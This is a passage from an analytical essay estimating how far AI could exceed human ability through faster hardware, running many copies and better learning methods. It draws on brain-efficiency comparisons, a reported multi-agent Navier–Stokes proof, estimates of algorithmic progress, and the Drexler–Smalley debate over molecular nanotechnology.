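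The figure for the brain is uncertain too. Merkle allowed one millisecond for a signal to cross each synapse. If that is the brain's basic step, the speed-up is 1,000 times instead of 10,000, which would still fit nearly three years of thinking into a day. More importantly, the calculation leaves out memory, since it assumes that every number is already where the transistors need it.

### Speed, power and memory

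Cannell's objection starts from an artificial brain that is as efficient as a real one and has a separate device for each synapse. At the brain's top speed of about 1,000 cycles a second, it would use 10 watts. At a million cycles a second it would use 10 kilowatts, and its surface would give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a GPU's. At a billion cycles a second it would use 10 megawatts, and Cannell calculates that it would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

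The machine in this example uses no more energy per thought than a person does. It runs a million times faster than a brain and draws ten megawatts, which costs about $1,000 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In that hour it would do 114 years of thinking. The difficulty is removing ten megawatts of heat from something the size of a head.

Defenders of the 10,000-fold figure reply that engineers can choose how to cool a machine, whereas only blood cools the brain. Nvidia's B200 gives off 1,000 watts from about 16 square centimetres of silicon, or about 60 watts per square centimetre. A brain gives off 12 watts, or about 0.02 watts per square centimetre if spread over the surface of a sphere of the same volume. The chip gives off about 3,000 times as much heat per square centimetre. If it uses 40 times as much energy per operation as the brain, it performs about 75 times as many operations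 per second for each square centimetre.

Engineers can also spread a machine out, within limits. A brain running 10,000 times faster would have a microsecond between spikes instead of a hundredth of a second. At half the speed of light, a signal travels 150 metres in that time, enough to cross a large data hall, but the switches in a present-day network would take up much of the microsecond.

Memory speed is a harder limit on present chips. A language model writes one token at a time, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and for each token the chip has to read the model's connection strengths from memory. A B200 holds 192 gigabytes and can read about 8 terabytes a second, so it can read its entire memory about 42 times a second. A model that fills the memory and uses every connection strength for every token can't write much faster than 42 tokens a second,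 however quickly the transistors switch.

Developers can loosen this limit by spreading a model over more chips, so that each has less to read, or by designing it to use only some of its connection strengths for each token. DeepSeek's V3.1, for example, has 671 billion connection strengths but uses only 37 billion per token. Some systems also predict several tokens ahead and check all the predictions in one reading of the connection strengths.

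A network the size of a brain would be much harder to speed up. If it performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at normal speed, running it 10,000 times faster would take about 4,400 B200s for the arithmetic alone. But Cannell estimates that its connection strengths fill 125 terabytes, and the chips would have to read them all a million times a second. That would take about 16 million B200s drawing 16 gigawatts. Most neurons aren't firing at any moment, so a design that read only the connections of neurons that had just fired might need a hundredth as many chips.

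Putting memory beside the processors also helps. The WSE-3, which Cerebras introduced in 2024, is a single chip the size of a dinner plate. It has only 44 gigabytes of memory but can read all of it about 480,000 times a second. Roughly 2,800 of them could hold the brain-sized network, and their memory would be fast enough to run it at nearly 5,000 times normal speed on about 65 megawatts. Nobody has linked that many to run one network, and the links between them would probably slow it down a great deal. Still, the calculation suggests that the memory limit comes mostly from how companies build chips today.

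Cannell concludes that even a superintelligence couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. That may well be right, but it compares two machines, and either could be far faster than a person.

For now, the memory limit makes it much easier to run more copies of a model than to run one copy faster. Once a chip has fetched a connection strength from memory, it can use that value for hundreds of copies at once. Cannell's 1,000 GPUs, for example, have enough memory between them to hold one brain-sized network, and enough processing power to run 1,000 copies of it at roughly human speed.

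### Ten bits a second

The speed of human thought is difficult to measure directly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, instead measured how much information human behaviour carries, and found a rate of about 10 bits a second.

They asked how many different things a person could do in the next second that would matter to the task. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among about 1,000 possible strings of letters each second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

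Slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits a second before starting to solve it. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds managed 17.7 bits a second. Professional StarCraft players reach about 10 bits a second in the video game. Some estimates are higher, such as 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages, but Zheng and Meister think that figure still counts much of the redundancy in language.

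The senses take in about a billion bits a second, while a person's behaviour carries about 10, roughly as much as a single neuron can transmit. Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to the fact that people pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. The prefrontal cortex alone has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain this limit. If Zheng and Meister are right, people are slow partly because of how the brain organises thought, and a brain with more power but the same organisation might be no faster.

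Other scientists object that the measure leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's basic posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. Angle's company makes brain implants, so it has a commercial interest in a higher figure, but the objection is reasonable. Jiang adds that people may have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that never shows in behaviour, though nobody has measured it.

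### How fast models write

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) offers a recent measure of a leading model's speed. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model worked for 88 hours on a famous problem about the motion of fluids and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Each agent therefore averaged about 41 tokens a second, including time spent waiting for programs to run. This is rough because OpenAI gives the number of agents only to the nearest order of magnitude.

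Other models have generated text much faster. In May 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured more than 2,500 tokens a second from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras chips, though Maverick was not one of the most capable models even then.

| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 |
| Expert typing | 120 |
| Clear narration | 160 |
| Reading | 340 to 540 |
| Skimming, with poorer comprehension | 700 |
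| One agent in OpenAI's run, on average | about 1,850 |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras chips | about 110,000 |

The OpenAI agents wrote about 12 times faster than a narrator speaks, and Llama 4 Maverick wrote about 700 times faster, both well short of 10,000 times.

But tokens per second don't directly measure how fast a model thinks. A model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance, and an expert may think for an hour before writing one line. At one bit per character, each OpenAI agent produced about 160 bits a second, 16 times the typist's rate. However, Zheng and Meister's method counts only information that affects the outcome, and an agent's reasoning includes many dead ends, so the agents' rate by that method is lower, perhaps much lower.

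Comparing how long people and machines take to do similar work is more useful. After the agents found their proof, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The mathematician Thomas Hales and his collaborators took from 2003 to 2014 to produce a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. That is more than 5,000 times as long, but the ratio is only suggestive, because the proofs are different and the tools have improved since. The ratio also reflects more than speed, because machines work around the clock and many copies can share a job.

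### What copying adds

Training a second human expert takes decades, but copying a trained model takes only minutes if there is enough hardware to run the copy. Each copy starts with all of the original's skills and can work all 8,760 hours of the year, more than four times as many as someone with a full-time job.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that copies have another advantage because they can share what they learn directly. If two copies start with the same connection strengths and train on different material, a developer can combine the changes so that each copy gains what the other learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same neurons and connections, so one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another's brain. They have to teach each other through language, which is far slower. A fast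 data-centre link could send all 1.5 terabytes of Kimi K3's connection strengths in 30 seconds, but sending them at 10 bits a second would take 38,000 years.

Hinton connects this advantage to energy use, because digital hardware has to behave identically from one chip to the next, and that reliability takes power. His paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) describes an alternative called mortal computation, in which a network learns to use the quirks of one particular piece of hardware. The network's knowledge is lost when that hardware fails, but the hardware can be cheap and use very little power. Hinton suggested that a network with a trillion connection strengths might have to work this way to run on a few watts.

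If he is right, the brain uses little power for the same reason it can't be copied, and part of what AI gets for its extra power is the ability to make copies. The 12-watt argument focuses on doing more operations and leaves this out.

Developers already combine learning this way during training, by running thousands of chips on different examples and merging the results. After release, a model's connection strengths usually stay fixed, so its copies share discoveries as people do, by writing to each other. They read and write faster than people, but each copy still has to spend time reading the others' messages and deciding which to believe.

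### What coordination costs

Copies help most when a task splits into parts that don't depend on each other. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of the work must be done in sequence, *N* copies can finish the job at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times faster than one. When 5 percent of the work is sequential, 10,000 copies are only about 20 times faster than one, and a million are hardly faster than that. If each of the 10,000 copies also runs ten times faster, they finish about 200 times faster than the original single copy, because the sequential part speeds up too. A single fast model can therefore finish a job sooner than many slower copies that produce tokens at the same total rate.

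Copies can also repeat each other's work. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model many independent attempts at fixing real software bugs. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each, and 56 percent with 250. That is about 3.5 times as many bugs for 250 times as many attempts, and only because automatic tests could identify the attempts that worked. Without such tests, someone has to find a good answer among hundreds of attempts.

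Yubin Kim and colleagues compared teams of AI agents with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Newer models may coordinate better, but they would still have to do dependent steps in order.

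Identical copies also share the same blind spots. A hundred copies with the same instructions may all try the same bad idea, whereas human experts with different training will make different mistakes, and some will notice what the others missed. Developers therefore have to introduce variety among the copies.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The problem OpenAI's agents solved had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether the speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

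OpenAI divided its agents into groups, gave them different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Agents could exchange messages only within their own group. Later, OpenAI used its Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received ideas from other groups in this way.

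The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, so a single agent at the same speed would have needed about 100 years, even if it wasted no time. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is about $1 to $10 for each hour an agent worked. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about three an hour each, and wrote 48,000 tokens for every message. Most of the writing was therefore private work, which suggests that the agents found plenty to do without constant discussion.

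Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can also break down with no outside force. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 176 times as many agent-hours but took less than twice as long. If the larger problem needed that much work, running more copies saved a great deal of time. But nobody has published a run of the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, so it isn't clear how many of the 10,000 were necessary.

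The agents also had human help. OpenAI's researchers started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous maths questions that carry a $1 million prize each. After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and showed them the Euler solution. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

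The agents also improved during the 88 hours, because OpenAI was still training the model and switched them to a better version when one became available. A human research team can't upgrade all its members' brains halfway through a project. Because of the upgrade, the result is partly due to better training, and the published figures don't separate that effect from the effect of the number of agents.

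## How much better learning methods could add

More power, speed and copies multiply what an AI can already do. A better learning method could make each AI more capable on the same chips, and the brain is the main reason to think such a method exists.

The argument is an existence proof. A brain goes from birth to expert ability on a few decades of experience and about 3,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, so at least one physically possible way of learning needs no more than that. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how far current AI falls short of the brain's method, and about whether anyone could find that method and run it efficiently on chips.

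### A childhood and a training run

| | A person | A recent leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Computation spent on learning | 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty years | around 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Language | about 100 million words by age 12 | 11 to 30 trillion words |
| Information taken in | about 300 terabytes through the eyes by age 12 | about 20 terabytes of text |
| Connections | about 150 trillion | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) to perhaps 10 trillion (Claude Mythos, by rumour) |

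The computing figures come from Cannell and Ostrovsky. Most of the other figures come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay by a LessWrong contributor. The word counts for models assume training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, the range for leading open models.

By these figures, a model uses 10 to 1,000 times as much computation as a person and reads 100,000 to 300,000 times as many words. The computing ratio is less certain than the reading ratio. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes to 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over thirty years, so the model might use anywhere from the same amount as a person to 10,000 times as much. The computing ratio is also rising, since the computation used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

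The comparison is a little unfair because the model learns dozens of languages and something about almost every academic subject, and no person learns more than a small part of that.

### Does a child really learn from less?

The LessWrong contributor thinks that unfair comparisons explain most of the gap in data. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after spending more than fifteen years learning how objects and people move. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by changing the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and keys were no longer recognisable. People who played the normal game finished it in under two minutes, while those who played the altered version took more than twenty, and many of them resorted to memorising moves.

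Children also learn from far more than words. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each carrying around 10 bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes' signals, this adds up to 300 terabytes by age 12, or 15 times the information in a leading model's training text.

Byrnes, the physicist who criticised Cannell's model of wires, replied in the comments that people born blind, or even deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data the senses send to the brain, so if the amount of data made children quick learners, blind children should be far behind. His reply is convincing about the quantity of data, but a new driver or game player still brings earlier learning to the task.

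Network size may account for another part of the gap, because larger networks generally learn more from each example. Developers have limited computing but plenty of text, so they train fairly small networks on enormous amounts of text. The human brain evolved under nearly the opposite conditions, with little data available in a lifetime, and the result was a huge network that can learn from few examples.

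The brain also seems to rehearse events in imagination, and some AI systems do something similar. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a video game and practises inside it. After about two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark score on 15 of them. It did much worse at games that require long exploration before any reward. Imagined practice saves data by using more computation for each real example, and the contributor expects most future gains in data efficiency to work this way. If so, an AI that learns from as few examples as a child could still need a data centre.

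### Byrnes's case for a few chips

By contrast, Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models are the wrong kind of AI, and that an undiscovered, more brain-like method could reach human ability at human speed on something like "one consumer gaming GPU". That GPU would be enough to train the AI as well as run it.

His main evidence is the cortex, which is made up of about 100 million repeating units with similar layers. He regards it as a single general-purpose learning method that starts out more or less blank. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and humans separated from chimpanzees too recently for evolution to have added much, so the method can't be very complicated. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the African savannah.

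Byrnes estimates that the necessary training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. He calls this a guess based on his opinions about what the brain computes. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his figure is about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s running at their peak could do that much computation in 23 days. Spread over thirty years, it is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. If Byrnes is right, either the brain does fairly little computing or the new method needs less computing than the brain does.

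Byrnes argues that such a valuable method could still be undiscovered, because people sometimes take a long time to find simple ideas. People could have put wheels on suitcases decades before they did, and researchers were confused about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework.

If he is right, a very large hardware overhang already exists. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), chip makers were producing close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If each GPU could run one AI at human speed, three years of production could run about 300 million AIs. Byrnes also expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions. Many of those GPUs are weaker than a good gaming card, which lowers the number, but chips in data centres raise it. In the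 third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

Memory requirements could greatly reduce the overhang. Cannell's estimates of the brain's storage run from 10 to 125 terabytes, while a high-end GPU holds about a tenth of a terabyte. An AI that needed all that storage would fill 100 to 1,250 GPUs. A data centre could still run many copies of one such network, but nobody could run it in a basement. Byrnes's version of the overhang therefore requires a method that uses little memory and learns quickly.

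In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people would build less efficient versions of the method first. Suppose an early version needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. At 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime, training it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, or about ten times as much as a recent frontier run. A large company could afford that, and would probably do it long before anyone made the method efficient enough for a single GPU. Greenblatt also doubts that simple ideas are quick to develop. He says the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide but took years of research to develop.

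Byrnes also expected language models to be limited roughly to what people already know. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that they can go beyond that, at least in mathematics. His claim that a much more efficient method exists could still be right.

### Cannell's case that little slack remains

Cannell thinks researchers have already found the brain's main method. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that evolution varied neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distantly related animals, and that deep learning researchers then rediscovered those solutions. He thinks brains and AI models are both large networks that approximate Bayesian inference, the mathematically ideal way to update beliefs on new evidence. A radically better design would have to be one that neither evolution nor these researchers had found.

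He compares AI to video games. Each new generation of hardware let programmers do new things, and within a few years they had found most of what it could do. No amount of clever programming will make a modern game engine run on an Atari 2600. If AI is similar, its ability depends mostly on total training computation, and no sudden trick will replace that.

Cannell estimates that a GPU-based system would need 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP to learn what a person learns. This is ten times his estimate for the brain, partly because GPUs are slow to fetch numbers from memory. GPT-4's training was within this range, and he considered GPT-4 an early form of general AI. He also denies that the Go program AlphaZero was especially efficient, since it surpassed people only after playing far more games than any human could in a lifetime.

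This view has held up fairly well. Models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP now match or beat skilled people at a good deal of intellectual work, and Cannell expected this to happen at roughly that amount of compute. But the models still learn less from each example than people do, so their way of learning and the brain's can't be equally good in every respect.

### How fast methods are improving

Most measurements suggest that better methods save a lot of computation every year, whereas the savings would be shrinking if there were little room left for improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they estimated about sixfold a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence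 Research Institute fitted a line to the most efficient models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated 16- to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares these estimates and adds a best guess.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
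| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The disagreement is partly about which models to compare. A reader of Scher's work pointed out that the high figure depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Any efficient model that catches up with them makes progress look very fast. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while Llama 3.1-405B took 31 million on better chips.

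Better data is another complication. Developers now pay experts to write training material, and they use large models to produce examples for small ones, a practice called distillation. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the ability of the larger model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training computation. The 3 percent excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Distillation also can't by itself produce a model better than any that already exists.

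The most serious challenge to the high figures is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold.

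They traced most of the rest to changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that nearly all language models now use. In their experiments, a modern Transformer was 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the largest experiment used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the trend holds, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of discoveries came from a single one, whose benefit grew as companies bought more chips.

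In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes uses this result to argue that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer have brought perhaps a tenfold gain, or 30 percent a year. He checked his view against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips and 8 from better data, though these are rough guesses chosen to fit the total. On his figures, software and data together improved about 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

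Epoch AI's best guess remains tenfold a year, partly because the low figures leave out newer kinds of training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. Even at twofold a year, methods would improve a thousandfold in a decade, so Cannell's case that there is little room for improvement looks too strong. His doubt that a huge improvement could come suddenly on fixed hardware is better founded. If the biggest gains appear only at large scale, better algorithms soon need more computing power than that hardware can supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model, in which ability stops rising once the algorithms have outgrown the available chips.

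### Whether AI now speeds this up

Developers increasingly use AI to look for better methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this inside Anthropic in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that AI ability was advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It found no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up, but outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

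OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Their success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He may well be right about the size of the gap, but doubling the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months is still fast progress.

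In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI models whether this process could sustain itself with no additional chips or researchers. He finds that it could only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and each doubling of research effort at least doubles the AI research labour that the same chips supply. His central estimate is that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of labour, barely above the threshold of one, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The process sustained itself in 49 percent of his simulations.

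The result depends heavily on the disputed rates of progress in the table. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress became self-sustaining, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments. If efficiency gains depend on scale, that omission makes the process look easier than it is.

### Forethought's estimate of the limits

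How far all this could go is even less certain. The research group Forethought tried to estimate this in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It measured improvement in terms of effective computing, the amount of computing that would achieve the same result with today's methods and chips.

| Source of improvement | How Forethought reached the figure | Orders of magnitude |
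|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match the brain, then 4 to 10 beyond it | 9 to 15 (midpoint 12) |
| Chip technology | from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | about 6 |
| Chip production on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply | about 5 |
| Chip production in space | a billion times more energy, using all the sun's output | about 9 more |

Together, software, chip technology and production on Earth come to about 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 with all the sun's energy.

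The software figure starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime and a guess that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution had to build the brain out of cells.

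The software total depends heavily on the guess about GPT-6, because the less computing AI needs to reach human ability, the less room better software has to improve it. Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier run is 10²⁶, a thousand times lower than that guess. If AI reaches human ability at 10²⁶, the gap to a human lifetime is two orders of magnitude and the software total falls to between 6 and 12.

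Forethought calculated an efficiency limit for chips from the Landauer limit, assuming that each operation erases about ten bits. It also cites an estimate that the present kind of chip can improve about 200-fold. That estimate looks reasonable, because a conventional digital multiplier that uses 2,000 electronvolts per operation would perform about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, 300 times today's figure. The remaining four orders of magnitude up to the Landauer-based limit would need switches that work differently from any in production.

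Forethought gets the production figure by multiplying two numbers. It supposes that AI's share of the world's electricity, which was 0.1 to 0.3 percent, could rise a hundredfold and that solar power could multiply the total energy supply by 3,000. The calculation ignores money, politics and the time needed to build everything. Software, the largest component of the overall estimate, has the least basis in physics. Forethought calls the whole piece a rough research note and warns that progress could slow long before any physical limit.

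### Beyond the best human experts

Greenblatt guesses that at the level of top human experts, each tenfold increase in effective computing adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. If that rate held throughout, a trillionfold increase, which is twelve tenfold increases, would add about 14 standard deviations. By comparison, the most able of eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above the average. Nobody knows what 14 more would look like, or whether the scale is still meaningful that far out.

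Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) approaches the same problem through research on human experts. Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions best achieve a goal. Experts recognise a situation and know what normally follows, so they seldom weigh every option. Sotala retells the psychologist Gary Klein's case of a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was too hot, too quiet and hardly affected by water. The floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in the basement, which the lieutenant hadn't known existed.

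People develop this kind of recognition by practising with good feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions by James Shanteau, in which chess masters, astronomers and test pilots performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists performed badly. The second group mostly worked in fields where they seldom found out quickly whether they were right. AI has likewise improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once. Better learning methods should help most where feedback is scarce but informative, because an AI can't make up for slow learning there with millions of practice attempts. They would help little where outcomes are mostly chance.

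Critics of superintelligence often cite such limits on prediction. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them. He concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence and that a rapid rise can't be ruled out. His evidence is stronger for the possibility of these gains than for any particular speed or size.

### What the brain guarantees

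Learning methods can be at least as efficient as the brain's, which reaches human ability on roughly 10²⁴ FLOP and 100 million words. Compared with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, this shows room for improvement of about two orders of magnitude in computation, or none if the brain computes as much as the top of Carlsmith's range. The room for improvement it shows in the amount of language is much larger, at about five orders of magnitude.

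However, the brain doesn't set an upper limit on how well a system can learn. Its design had to fit in less than a gigabyte of DNA, and it learns from whatever experience one life happens to provide, so it would be surprising if it were the best possible learner. But studying the brain doesn't show how much better a learner could be, and Forethought's estimate of a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is an informed guess.

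The existence proof also doesn't show when a better learning method will arrive. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard takes the gap in data efficiency as a sign that human-level AI is far off, because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes agrees that something basic is missing, but thinks someone will probably find it within 5 to 25 years. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the later such a method arrives, the more hardware there will be to run it.

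## Whether human slowness is what holds nanotechnology back

According to Premise 3, some technologies don't exist yet because humans think slowly, and its main example is molecular nanotechnology. If that is right, an AI that thinks faster, runs as more copies or learns in a better way could develop nanotechnology soon after it arrives. But if the obstacle is missing instruments or difficult chemistry, the same AI would spend much of its time waiting for laboratories.

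### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler brought the idea to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Its central machine is the assembler, a robot arm about fifty million times shorter than a human one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a passage in which a tape controls the arm while conveyors bring it molecules, and each group of atoms bonds to the unfinished product on contact. Small parts can move very quickly, so Drexler expected the arm to keep pace with a fast enzyme, which handles almost a million molecules a second. At a million atoms a second, an assembler made of a billion atoms could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The copies would build copies too, and after ten hours there would be nearly 69 billion assemblers.

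Drexler set out the physics in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* recounts that he chose machines that were easy to analyse rather than the best possible ones. They include a gear of about 3,500 atoms and computers made of sliding diamond rods. He later replaced the free-roaming assembler with a nanofactory, in which tiny arms are fixed in place along a production line. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that hoped to build one, describes a machine that might fit on a desk and turn natural gas or propane into diamond-like products.

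Engineers can design a machine before anyone has the tools to build it, provided they know how its parts will behave. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected AI systems to do this far faster than people, so that a stock of finished designs would be ready when the first assembler worked. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, has also hoped for systems that design nanofactory products thousands of times faster than human teams.

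Such a stock of designs would become a capability overhang as soon as somebody built an assembler. Until then, more product designs would not bring any product closer. A fast AI could also work on the first assembler, but that would help only if a lack of good designs is what prevents people from building one.

### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler and Richard Smalley of Rice University had the best-known dispute over whether chemistry permits assemblers. Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-like carbon molecules. Their letters appear in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

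In 2001 Smalley raised two objections in *Scientific American*. He argued that an assembler would have to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it, and there isn't room for that many fingers. The fingers would also stick to whatever they carried, because they too are made of atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed using fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in cells that build proteins) also work without fingers.

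Smalley used Drexler's comparison with enzymes to argue against him. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't build anything that water would destroy, and biology has never made silicon crystals, steel or titanium. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody knew.

Drexler replied that a nanofactory resembles a factory more than a cell. Holding two molecules in the right position makes them collide at the best angle over a trillion times a second and keeps them away from other molecules they might react with. By his calculations, well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would pick another. Smalley thought very few reactions would work, because an arm that moves in only a few directions can't steer all the atoms in a reacting molecule.

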